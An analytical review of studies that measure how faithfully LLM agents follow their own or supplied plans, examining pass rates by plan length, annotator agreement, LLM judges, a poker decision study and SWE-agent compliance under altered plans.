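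An all-or-nothing rule is especially sensitive to the number of steps. If an agent has a 90% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, it will complete a five-step plan 59% of the time and a ten-step plan 35% of the time. A lower pass rate on longer plans is therefore not enough to show that agents lose track of them.

Oota and colleagues break down their results by plan length, so we can check them against this arithmetic. With Qwen3.6-35B on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites, 31.5% of traces passed when the plan had four or five steps and 17.9% when it had six or seven. If we take the middle of each range and assume a constant chance of about 77% of passing each step, the pass rate would fall to 19%, so the extra steps alone could account for nearly all of the decline. On ALFWorld, the same model's pass rate fell from 36.5% to 9.5%, where the same calculation predicts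 23%, so something else must have contributed. Agents may lose track of longer plans, but harder tasks also tend to get longer plans, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

Step size can even reverse a comparison between models. On ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B had the lowest overall pass rate of the three models tested, at 21.5%, but the highest on plans of four or five steps, at 49.6% against less than 37% for the other two. Part of the reason is that Gemma wrote longer plans, averaging 7.6 steps against about 6 for the others. It also did worse than the others on plans of six or seven steps. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem only because their prompt supplies the plan, with the same four phases for every model. When agents write their own plans, researchers need to compare plans of similar length or rewrite them all at the same level of detail.

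### Dealing with announced revisions

An agent that announces a change of plan should not get the same score as one that ignores its plan without saying so. The simplest way to separate them is to cut the trace wherever the agent announces a change. The checker then aligns the actions before the cut with the steps the agent had reached by then, and the actions after it with the revised steps.

Suppose the agent in the running example had announced, before testing, that it would run only the parser's own test. The single test would then match the revised plan, leaving two departures instead of three. The agent would have done 4 of the 5 steps in the revised plan, but still only 3 of the 5 in the plan its user approved. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first measures how well the agent followed its latest plan and the second measures how much of the approved plan it carried out.

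An announcement counts only if it comes before the test runs and is specific enough to produce a new step. "I'll adjust my approach to testing" is too vague because it doesn't name an action that the checker can match.

Oota and colleagues use two measures that treat revisions differently. Their verifier checks for the steps of the declared plan. They instruct their LLM judge, which scores adherence separately, to use the active plan after an explicit revision and not to penalise an agent for departing from steps it has replaced.

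However, a high score against the active plan can be too easy to get when the agent can change the remaining steps to fit what has just happened. On ALFWorld, Oota and colleagues' step-by-step executor, which may revise the remaining plan after each result, completed 100% of its planned steps with all three models, but with DeepSeek-V4 it failed more than a third of the tasks. An agent that rewrote its plan before every action would also score 100%. Evaluations should therefore report the number of revisions and the share of the original steps that the agent carried out, along with the score against the active plan.

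## How reliable the measurements are

A fidelity score depends on many small judgements about what the agent planned, what it did, and whether the two match. Researchers can test these judgements by having two people, or a person and a program, make them separately and then comparing the results.

### How often people agree

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for lucky matches. Let *p_o* be the share of cases on which two people agree, and *p_e* the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of verdicts at random. Then

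κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. Two raters who each mark 90% of traces as failures at random will agree on about 82% of them, but their kappa will be about 0.

Oota and colleagues gave two annotators the same 100 traces from ALFWorld, the household text game, and asked whether each trace preserved the structure of its plan. The annotators agreed on 71 of them, with a kappa of 0.35. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 55 by chance, so their agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa was 0.42 for traces from Gemma-4-26B, 0.37 for DeepSeek-V4 and 0.19 for Qwen3.6-35B, though only 18 traces came from Qwen. Disagreement is unsurprising with plans like the one for the two pillows, where the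 annotator has to decide whether "look around" counts as a step.

The rule-based verifier agreed with the two annotators about as well as a third person would have, with a kappa of 0.31 for one and 0.34 for the other. Oota and colleagues take this as a sign that the verifier has no systematic bias, but kappa doesn't show whether the verifier was too strict or too lenient. A better test would be to compare the number of the 100 traces that the verifier passed with the number that each annotator passed.

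Liu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99 for a different task, identifying the phase of work an action belongs to. Two of them labelled 320 of SWE-agent's actions without seeing the program's labels. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters, and here it measures agreement among the two people and the program.

This task is much easier. The program labels a new test as reproduction if it comes before the first edit to the application's code and as validation if it comes after, so an annotator who knows the rule has little to decide. The high kappa shows that people and the program apply the rule the same way, but a test labelled "reproduction" may not have reproduced the bug.

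The sample also made the check easier to pass. Liu and colleagues took 20 traces from each of four models and selected the first action of each planned phase. This gave 320 actions, or four per trace, so every sampled trace must have contained all four phases. The check therefore couldn't show whether the program ever reports a phase as skipped when the agent carried it out. It also didn't cover actions outside the plan, such as running the repository's existing tests, even though these actions lower a trace's score.

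Part of the gap between 0.99 and 0.35 arises because a phase label concerns one action, while a verdict on structure depends on every step. Annotators can agree on most individual steps and still often disagree about whether the agent followed the whole plan. For example, two annotators who agreed on 95% of individual steps would agree on all six steps of a six-step plan only 74% of the time. They might still reach the same verdict in some of the other cases, because one clearly missing step is enough to fail the trace.

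### What disagreement does to a published rate

If each trace has one correct verdict and each annotator independently gets it wrong with the same probability, an error rate of about 18% would produce the 71% agreement that Oota and colleagues found. If the verifier had the same error rate, both on traces that followed their plans and on traces that didn't, and only 10% of traces followed their plans, it would pass about 24% of traces, and about two-thirds of those passes would be wrong.

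The error could also go the other way. A verifier that never passed a bad trace but failed three in ten good ones would report 24% when the true rate was 34%. Both calculations are illustrations, and they assume each trace has one correct verdict, which may be wrong for ambiguous traces. Still, they suggest that a pass rate in the twenties, like the verifier's for ALFWorld, could be off by ten percentage points in either direction. Oota and colleagues report much narrower margins, but these cover only the variation between repeated runs. The same verifier scored every run, so repeating the runs doesn't remove its errors.

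Comparisons are more reliable than absolute rates, provided the verifier is equally accurate on both sides. With errors on 18% of traces, a true difference of 30 points would be measured as about 19, so a large measured difference probably reflects a real one. A measured difference of three or four points between two models is weak evidence that they differ. Comparisons between short and long plans are less reliable, because every extra step gives the verifier another chance to miss a match, which would exaggerate any decline in plan-following as plans get longer.

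Phase scores have less of this problem, but they measure something coarser, and near-perfect agreement about labels cannot make up for that.

### Language models as judges

Reading traces by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge instead. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, tested one that scores plan adherence. "GPA" stands for Goal-Plan-Action, a framework that separately evaluates whether the plan suits the goal, whether the actions follow the plan, and whether the result meets the goal. Each of these has its own judge and prompt, and other judges assess qualities such as logical consistency and tool use. A judge gives the whole trace a score from 0 to 3 and cites where it found faults.

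The researchers divided the work among several judges because a single judge struggles with long traces. On the TRAIL benchmark, which they cite, the strongest models of the time reached only 11% accuracy at finding, locating and classifying errors all at once. In the researchers' own test, the separate judges together caught 95% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 55% for TRAIL's single judge. This comparison somewhat favors the group, because an error counts as caught if any one of its judges flags it.

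The traces came from Open Deep Research, a research agent from Hugging Face. Its manager writes a plan and delegates parts of it to a search agent, which writes its own plans. Experts had already marked the errors in these traces, and annotators working with Jia and colleagues then decided which judge or judges should catch each one. The test set had 59 traces and 281 errors, 65 of which concerned plan adherence. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.

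Of the 65 adherence errors, 52 (80%) were high-impact, compared with 46% of all the errors in the test set. The experts were marking errors, so they probably left out sensible departures from plans. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that most departures do serious harm.

The adherence judge flagged 58 of the 65 adherence errors that the annotators counted, a *recall* of 0.89. It also flagged 53 errors that the annotators had not counted as adherence errors, so its *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, was only 0.52. Counting its flags would give 111 adherence errors instead of 65.

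Jia and colleagues caution that the data contain too few adherence errors to evaluate this judge reliably. The extra flags may also be less of a failure than they seem, because the judge's reported accuracy of 0.79 is consistent with all 53 of them falling on errors that people had marked but assigned to other judges. If so, the judge's labels differ from people's only in the type of error.

Such disagreements arise easily. In one trace, the agent had planned to check a statistic with its search tool but answered from memory. Jia and colleagues give this as an example of a logical inconsistency, but it is just as clearly a skipped step. The judge's precision was also higher for high-impact errors (0.75) than for medium-impact ones (0.26).

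The judge's scores for whole traces look much better, with a correlation of 0.92 with human scores and a kappa of 0.77. This is compatible with the low precision, because a judge can correctly rank traces by how well the agent followed its plan while misclassifying many individual faults. Jia and colleagues also ran the judge five times on each test trace, and agreement between the runs was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for graded scores. This measures only consistency, since a judge that made the same mistake every time would get a perfect 1.

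The judge is therefore better suited to ranking traces than to counting departures. It would also make a good first filter if a person checks every flag, as Jia and colleagues suggest.

Jia and colleagues' results may not carry over to other agents. Their prompt described how Open Deep Research works and included examples from the other half of the same dataset, and their test left out TRAIL's coding traces. Oota and colleagues adapted the framework for their own adherence judge, but they used different models, a rewritten prompt and different tasks. The good agreement that Jia and colleagues found is a reason to try such a judge, but it doesn't validate Oota and colleagues' scores.

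### Reading a decision from free text

Both judges and verifiers depend on correctly identifying what the agent intended. Wang's poker study shows that a program can get this badly wrong when it infers the intention from the agent's reasoning.

Wang had four agents, all running the same model with different prompts, play Texas Hold'em. Wang prompted one agent to reason step by step, write its decision on a line marked "DECISION", and then give its action in a format the game could carry out. Wang compared the decision with the action in two ways, using one program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and another that read the marked line.

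| Model | Mismatch, searching the reasoning | Responses with a readable decision | Mismatch, reading the marked line | Responses with a readable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 33.3% | 44% | 0.0% | 98% |

The phrase search found no decision in a quarter to more than half of the responses. What it did find was often an option that the agent had mentioned and then rejected. DeepSeek-v4-pro, which wrote the longest reasoning, had the highest mismatch rate by the first method and no mismatches by the second. Its sample was only 50 hands, compared with 200 for each of the other models, so a true rate of up to about 4% would be consistent with finding none.

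These figures are a strong reason not to search free text for an agent's intentions, but they don't show that every reported mismatch is a reading error. When the agent has written its plan as a list, as in much of the work on longer tasks, a program has to infer less about what the agent intended. The harder problem is then matching actions to the steps they carry out, which the poker study doesn't address.

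### When the decision doesn't follow from the reasons

Wang then checked whether the decisions followed from the reasoning. In a separate run of 50 hands, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down four things before acting: its *equity* (roughly, its chance of winning the hand), the *pot odds* (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), a rule for choosing an action by comparing the two, and its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. For comparison, Wang estimated the true equity with 500 simulated deals and applied nearly the same rule to it.

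The agent's decision matched this reference in 60.6% of 791 cases. In 65% of the errors Wang could interpret, the agent had stated the rule correctly and estimated its inputs plausibly, but chose an action the rule did not allow. Another 19% came from bad estimates of equity, and 16% were close calls.

In one case, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It correctly worked out that the threshold for raising was 0.30, wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it, and called. In 97% of the misapplications, the rule required a raise and the agent did something more cautious, whereas simple arithmetic mistakes would probably go in both directions. On average, the agent's stated equity was 0.22 above the threshold.

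Wang concludes that the agent clearly knows the rule but has difficulty applying it. The main experiment supports this. One of its four prompts gave the agent the rule without asking for visible reasoning, and the agent's decisions matched the reference only 49–55% of the time, the lowest or near-lowest rate for every model.

Another possible explanation is that the agent copied out the rule without adopting it, because the prompt in the separate run dictated the wording. The rule is also crude, since good players don't raise every time the odds are in their favour, and Wang presents it as a fixed reference, not as the best way to play. Some of the caution may have come from the model following its own poker strategy instead of the instruction. The 65% figure therefore measures how often errors came from not applying a prescribed rule, not how often the agent reasoned badly. It also comes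 from a single small model.

Either explanation matters for plans. A plan is more like the rule than like the final decision, because the agent writes it first and then has to apply it to the situation. In the poker task, errors were most common in applying the rule, which is the step most like following a plan.

### From one decision to a ten-step plan

The near-perfect match between the poker agents' decisions and actions is only weak evidence that agents follow long plans. The poker agents had no new results to read between deciding and acting, so they could match the decision by simply repeating it. Each decision also needed only one action, from a short list of legal moves, while a step in a long plan may need many actions.

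If an agent departed from each step 1.8% of the time, the highest rate Wang found with the marked line, it would complete a ten-step plan without a departure 83% of the time. At 0.3%, it would do so 97% of the time. Both calculations assume that an agent is as likely to carry out a step it wrote down long ago as a decision it has just stated, and the poker study gives no evidence for that.

Researchers could adapt Wang's method to longer tasks by making the agent name the current step of its plan before every action. A program could then match each action to the step it was meant to serve, although someone would still have to judge whether the action carried out that step. But this could change the behaviour they want to measure, a concern Wang also raises about the four-line format. An agent that has to consult its plan before every action will probably follow it more closely.

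## How often agents keep to plans they wrote themselves

Oota and colleagues' Plan+ReAct experiments provide the most detailed figures for self-written plans. The model first chooses one of four planning styles and writes a plan in that style. A generic ReAct loop running the same model then receives the plan only as context. The rule-based verifier passes a trace if every checkable step in the plan has a match in the trace, in the order the plan declares.

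They tested Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma-4-26B and the Flash version of DeepSeek-V4 on four benchmarks. Mind2Web has 1,341 website tasks and WebArena has 204. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported problems in real software projects. Each model attempted each task three times with different random seeds, for a total of up to about 19,600 traces.

Two details of the set-up could affect how well agents kept to their plans. Every run ended after at most 24 actions, however long the plan was. By default, the scaffold also removed the model's earlier private reasoning from the context, so an agent could still read its plan but might no longer have its reasons for including a step.

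### Results by benchmark and model

The table lists the percentage of traces that passed, first overall and then by the number of steps in the plan.

| Benchmark | Model | All plans | Average steps | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 6.2 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 6.1 | 66.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
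| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 7.6 | 91.7 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 4.8 | 73.3 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 4.8 | 62.4 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 5.7 | 70.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 4.6 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 4.8 | 47.9 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
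| SWE-bench | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 5.6 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 5.1 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 | 24.7 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2 | 6.7 | 65.9 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 | 5.4 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4 | 5.6 | 76.1 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 32.5 |

Some cells are based on very few traces, especially those for the longest plans. The figures for ALFWorld plans of fewer than four steps also varied widely between repeats, with a standard deviation as high as 38 points for DeepSeek-V4.

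On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, agents kept between 12% and 45% of their plans intact. The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for the same benchmarks, a range that excludes Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench.

The WebArena figures in the paper's text also differ from those in its table. The text gives a pass rate of 65.6–69.1% and an average plan length of 3.3–3.8 steps, while the table gives 42.2–67.9% and 5.1–6.7 steps. The difference matters because Oota and colleagues treat WebArena as a special case with short plans. If the table is right, WebArena plans were about as long as those on the other benchmarks, and among plans of four or more steps, every model did better on WebArena than on any other benchmark.

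Agents may really be more faithful on WebArena, but the verifier's matching rules may also be looser there. The rules differ for each benchmark, and Oota and colleagues checked them against human judgement only on ALFWorld, where the agreement was weak.

Excluding plans with no checkable steps could also greatly affect Gemma's rate on ALFWorld. A breakdown by planning style covers about 77 of the 134 tasks per repeat for Gemma, compared with 119 for DeepSeek-V4 and 117 for Qwen. (These counts are approximate because each is the lowest of the three repeats.) If the verifier could not score Gemma's other 57 tasks, its true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 55%.

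### What a failed trace can mean

An agent with a low pass rate may still have carried out most of its planned steps. Suppose an agent writes five-step plans and 25% of its traces pass. It carried out 85% of its planned steps if every failed trace missed just one, and 25% if every failed trace missed all five. If each step had the same chance of being missed, independently of the others, the figure would be about 76%.

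Some agents may also have run out of actions before finishing their plans. An ALFWorld agent often has to search several places for an object, and each visit uses one of its 24 actions. If it is still searching when the run ends, it fails the verifier's test without having abandoned its plan. Even an executor that held the model to a fixed plan completed every step in only 54–73% of ALFWorld tasks within the same limit.

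Other agents succeeded despite departing from their plans. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of ALFWorld tasks, but only 27% of its scored traces passed the verifier. Even if it succeeded in every trace that the verifier excluded, it would still have completed more than a tenth of all the tasks without keeping to its plan.

The reverse happened on Mind2Web, where DeepSeek-V4 kept 44.6% of its plans but completed only 3.8% of the tasks. At least nine in ten of the plans it kept therefore led to failure, though it got 41% of the individual steps right.

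Writing a plan made little difference to success overall. Compared with a ReAct loop that received no plan, the success rate rose in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other six. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. The plans may have had little effect on what the agents did, or changed their behaviour without improving it.

### Do agents lose track of longer plans?

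Oota and colleagues conclude that agents depart from their plans more as plans get longer. Pass rates fall with length in nearly every row of the table, but some of that fall occurs because a plan passes only if the agent carries out every step. To see how much, suppose the agent carries out each step with probability *q*, independently of the others. A plan of *n* steps then passes with probability *q^n*, so *q* is the *n*th root of the pass rate.

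On Mind2Web, 24.8% of Gemma's plans with four or five steps passed, compared with 13.4% of those with six or seven. If we use the middle of each range as the number of steps, *q* is 0.248^(1/4.5) = 0.73 for the shorter plans and 0.134^(1/6.5) = 0.73 for the longer ones. Gemma was just as likely to carry out each step in the longer plans, even though their pass rate was just over half that of the shorter ones.

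On ALFWorld, by contrast, Gemma's pass rate fell from 49.6% to 4.8%. Because *q* also fell, from 0.86 to 0.63, the extra steps alone cannot explain the decline.

The next table gives the same calculation for every model and benchmark. Each cell shows *q* for plans of four or five steps, then for plans of six or seven. These estimates come from simple arithmetic on the published rates and do not appear in the paper.

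| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.86 → 0.63 |
| Mind2Web | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.73 |
| SWE-bench | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.64 → 0.61 |
| WebArena | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.91 |

*q* changes by less than 0.03 in ten of the twelve cells, so the extra steps account for nearly all of the decline in pass rates over this range, except for Qwen and Gemma on ALFWorld.

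The most likely reason for those two exceptions is that longer ALFWorld plans go with harder tasks. Expert demonstrations average 4.58 steps for moving one object and 8.65 for moving two. An agent moving two objects has to search more within the same 24 actions. Even on ALFWorld, a longer plan doesn't always make an agent less reliable, since DeepSeek-V4's *q* barely changed there.

The estimates fit less well for very short plans. On Mind2Web, 62–73% of plans with fewer than four steps passed. If these plans averaged three steps, *q* was 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.73–0.81 for plans of four or five steps and 0.76–0.80 for plans of eight to ten. Agents were therefore more reliable per step on the shortest plans, but there is little sign of a further decline beyond about four steps.

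The calculation treats steps as independent, but an agent that never finds the mug cannot wash it or put it in the coffee machine. A steady *q* could also result from two effects that cancel out, for example if agents lose track of long plans but write such plans mostly for tasks with obvious steps. Researchers could separate these effects by giving agents the same task with plans of different lengths.

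### Different types of plan

The plans come in four styles. A sequential plan is meant to be revised as results come in, while a predefined plan is a fixed list. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals, each with its own steps, and a search plan sets out several alternatives. Under Plan+ReAct, the styles differ only in how the plan is written, because the same loop carries out all of them.

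The table shows the percentage of traces that passed for the first three styles, with the average number of steps in brackets. A dash means there were no plans, or too few to give a useful figure. Oota and colleagues give no breakdown for WebArena or for Gemma on SWE-bench.

| Benchmark | Model | Sequential | Predefined | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 30.5 (5.3) | – | – |
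| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 30.5 (5.0) | – | 4.6 (9.1) |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 49.4 (4.3) | – | 0.8 (10.0) |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 56.6 (4.1) | 29.0 (4.7) | 14.5 (9.8) |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 51.0 (3.6) | 25.8 (4.1) | 17.3 (6.6) |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 69.8 (2.8) | – | 22.6 (6.1) |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 23.0 (4.6) | 29.6 (4.1) | – |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 21.4 (4.7) | 28.2 (4.3) | 14.5 (8.6) |

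Hierarchical plans have the lowest pass rates, which Oota and colleagues take as evidence that a generic ReAct loop is particularly bad at preserving plans with several levels. But the hierarchical plans were also roughly twice as long as the others. We can allow for this by estimating *q* from the average lengths. For Qwen on SWE-bench, *q* is 0.72 for sequential plans and 0.80 for hierarchical ones, so Qwen was no worse at carrying out each step of a hierarchical plan. On ALFWorld, *q* is still lower for hierarchical plans, falling from 0.79 to 0.71 for Qwen and from 0.85 to 0.62 for Gemma. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4's *q* for hierarchical plans is 0.82, between 0.87 for sequential plans and 0.77 for predefined ones.

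These estimates are rougher than the ones by length, because using an average length overestimates *q* when plans vary a lot in length, as hierarchical plans may well do. They still show that length explains much of the apparent weakness of hierarchical plans.

On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept 57% of its sequential plans and 29% of its predefined ones. The predefined plans were only about half a step longer, so length does not explain the gap. On SWE-bench, predefined plans were kept slightly more often. The models chose a style for each task themselves, so they may have used the two kinds of plan for different kinds of task.

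A model's overall rate also depends on the style of plan it writes. On Mind2Web, Gemma followed only 28% of its plans, compared with 45% for DeepSeek-V4, but it followed 70% of its sequential plans, a higher rate than DeepSeek-V4's. Gemma's overall rate was low largely because it wrote hierarchical plans for about four tasks in five, whereas DeepSeek-V4 wrote sequential plans for nearly two-thirds.

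Search plans almost never passed. Gemma wrote at least 55 of them in each repeat on Mind2Web, and fewer than 1% passed. The low pass rate is weak evidence about fidelity because a search plan lists alternatives, and Oota and colleagues warn against comparing search plans with the other three styles.

### Evidence from failed runs

In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs and identified the critical failure in each, meaning the first failure from which the agent never recovered. They sorted these failures into nine categories, one of which is failure to follow instructions or the agreed plan.

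| Source of the failed runs | Failed runs | Critical failure was in following instructions or the plan |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service for a shop | 39 | 20.5% |
| Flash, diagnosis of faults in cloud services | 42 | 23.8% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 44 | 18.2% |
| Runs from two earlier studies of failure | 45 | 33.3% |

These percentages come to about 41 of the 170 runs, or 24%. Agents misread a tool's output more often, in about 52 runs. In about 13 runs, the agent misunderstood what the user wanted and made the wrong plan. Three annotators independently labelled 30 of the runs and agreed closely, with an average kappa of 0.89.

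However, besides departures from a self-written plan, the category covers breaches of company policy, breaches of orders from a coordinating agent, and actions that nobody planned. The shop agent works under a written policy and the Flash agents follow a troubleshooting guide, so many of their failures probably concern instructions they did not write. Magentic-One is closer to an agent following its own plan, because its orchestrator plans the work and directs specialised agents, but it contributed only about eight of the 41 failures.

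The percentages also cover only failed runs. Barke and colleagues ran the shop agent, which used GPT-4o, on 115 tasks, and 39 runs failed. About eight of those failures were in the adherence category, which is 21% of failed runs but 7% of all runs. The agent may have departed from its instructions in more than 7% of runs, since it may have recovered from some departures and others may have done no harm.

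Barke and colleagues also built a program that diagnoses failures automatically. When they applied it to 1,022 traces from an earlier study, the most common type it reported was failure to follow the plan. This is weaker evidence than the hand-labelled runs, because even in its best configurations the program chose the right category for only 46–66% of those runs. They also noticed that on τ-bench, a language-model judge without the program's evidence used the plan-adherence category as a catch-all.

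The earlier study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), covers 1,642 traces from teams of agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of that period. Its classification, MAST, has 14 types of failure. One of them, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, accounts for 13.2% of the failures. The 14 percentages add up to 100%, so this is a share of all recorded failures, and the share of runs containing a mismatch could be higher or lower. The category covers reasoning in general, so it may include agents that contradict what they have just said as well as agents that depart from a plan they wrote at the start.

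Of the 281 errors Jia and colleagues counted, 65 (23%) were adherence errors. This is close to the 24% in *AgentRx*, but the similarity means little because the *AgentRx* figure is a share of failed runs, not of errors. The *AgentRx* and MAST figures are also not fully independent, because 35 of the runs that Barke and colleagues labelled for *AgentRx* came from MAST.

All three counts suggest that departures from plans or instructions are a common kind of failure. They don't measure how often agents depart from their plans, because they leave out runs in which an agent did so and nothing went wrong.

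### Larger and newer models

The models in these studies are small, mid-sized or more than a year old. A limited search found no comparable rate at which the largest commercial models of 2026 follow their own plans. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) measures how much of its plan a web agent completes, but it tests the smaller models GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Its results give some reason to doubt that shorter plans are easier to follow. Gemini wrote the most compact plans of the three models but completed the smallest share of them, and 41% of its actions were redundant. A short plan may fit more work into each step, and a model that handles web pages badly will struggle even when its plan is short.

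Larger models may well be more reliable, but keeping to a long plan requires very high reliability at each step. The highest value of *q* in the estimates by length is 0.93, for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena. At that rate, an agent would keep to about half of its ten-step plans. To keep to 90% of them, it would have to carry out each step 99% of the time.

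## What agents do with a plan given to them

When an agent writes its own plan, it is hard to tell whether the plan shaped the agent's behaviour or only described what the agent would have done anyway. If the plan comes from the prompt instead, researchers can change it and rerun the same agent on the same problems. Liu and colleagues did this with SWE-agent's standard plan of navigation, reproduction, patching and validation.

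### Eight versions of one plan

One study ran SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3, and the small coding model Devstral-small. Each model tried to fix the bugs in SWE-bench Verified under eight settings.

| Setting | Work that complies with the plan, in order |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
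| No plan | Anything |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Existing tests added | Run existing tests, navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, run existing tests again |
| Summary added | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, summarise the changes |
| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminders | The standard plan, repeated every five steps |

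The current version of the study covers 21,120 traces. The detailed scores below come from an earlier version, which had 16,991. The larger total matches 528 problems run ten times per model, once in each setting and twice more with the standard plan. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times to check how much the results varied by chance. Between 287 and 401 problems per model had the same outcome each time, and compliance scores on those problems were nearly the same as on the full set. The altered plans apparently had only one run each, so small differences between settings may be noise.

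They labeled the traces with a method from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025). The method turns each trace into a graph of the agent's distinct actions, and then into a string of letters for the phases of work. A run that navigates, reproduces the bug, patches it, validates the patch, and then patches and validates again becomes N R P V P V. A program can compare this string with the plan.

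The four phases simplify what the agent reads. *ContextWeaver* (2026), a paper on how agents manage their memory, prints a SWE-agent prompt with five steps. The first is a suggestion that "it might be a good idea" to find and read the relevant code. The next three are direct instructions to write and run a script that reproduces the error, edit the source code, and rerun the script. The last is to think about edge cases. The compliance score does not distinguish between an agent that passes over the suggestion by reproducing the bug before reading the code and one that ignores an instruction by never reproducing the bug.

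### How each model departs from the standard plan

The table shows average scores under the standard plan, with 1 being perfect. Liu and colleagues report separate averages for runs that fixed the bug and runs that did not. The figures here combine the two, weighted by each model's success rate.

| Model | Phases covered | Order | Absence of unplanned kinds of work | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
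| Devstral-small | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Devstral-small nearly always covers the four phases in order. It scores 0.80 in the fourth column, which is the score for a run with one kind of unplanned work, so almost every run must have included some, such as running the project's existing tests. Liu and colleagues call the model's overall compliance low for this reason, but it is still the highest among the four models and close to 0.93, the maximum for runs with one kind of unplanned work.

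GPT-5 mini also runs existing tests in most attempts and usually skips reproducing the bug. Liu and colleagues think it adapts to the problem. When the bug report contains enough information to find the fault, the model goes straight from navigation to patching. It reproduces the bug more often on harder problems.

The scores by difficulty only partly support this explanation. In runs that fixed the bug, GPT-5 mini covered 72% of the planned phases on easy problems, 71% on medium ones and 85% on hard ones. In runs that failed, coverage fell as problems got harder, from 82% to 76% to 62%. The model probably failed on most hard problems, so it may well have covered less of the plan on them than on easy ones. However, these figures include every phase, so an agent that gives up before validating will score badly even if it reproduced the bug. Liu and colleagues' diagrams of the order of work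 in each run are better evidence about reproduction itself, and they show a thicker path from navigation to reproduction for harder problems.

DeepSeek-V3 does almost nothing outside the plan, but leaves out about one phase in four. Both DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes reproduce the bug first and navigate afterwards, but such changes of order are much less common than omissions. A run with a misplaced phase loses at least 0.25 in the order column. The average gap between coverage and order is about 0.05 for both models, so at most about one run in five had a phase out of place.

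DeepSeek-R1 has the lowest overall score, only slightly below GPT-5 mini's. It skips more phases than the other models and adds unplanned work in most of its runs.

### Taking the plan away

To see how much of each model's compliance came from the plan, Liu and colleagues deleted it and left only the request to fix the issue.

Most of Devstral-small's runs still followed the standard order, with some other work in between. GPT-5 mini also kept to its usual pattern, often without reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly navigated, patched and stopped. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan.

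Devstral-small had the highest compliance score under the standard plan, but its behaviour depended on the plan much less than DeepSeek-V3's did. DeepSeek-V3 covered about three of the four phases with the plan and usually two without it, so the plan evidently made it do more, though it did not follow it fully. Someone choosing a model to carry out an unusual plan would therefore learn little from a high score on the standard one.

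### Leaving out a phase

In two other settings, the plan omitted either the reproduction phase or the validation phase. The plans did not prohibit the missing phase, so an agent that carried it out anyway was adding to its instructions rather than disobeying them.

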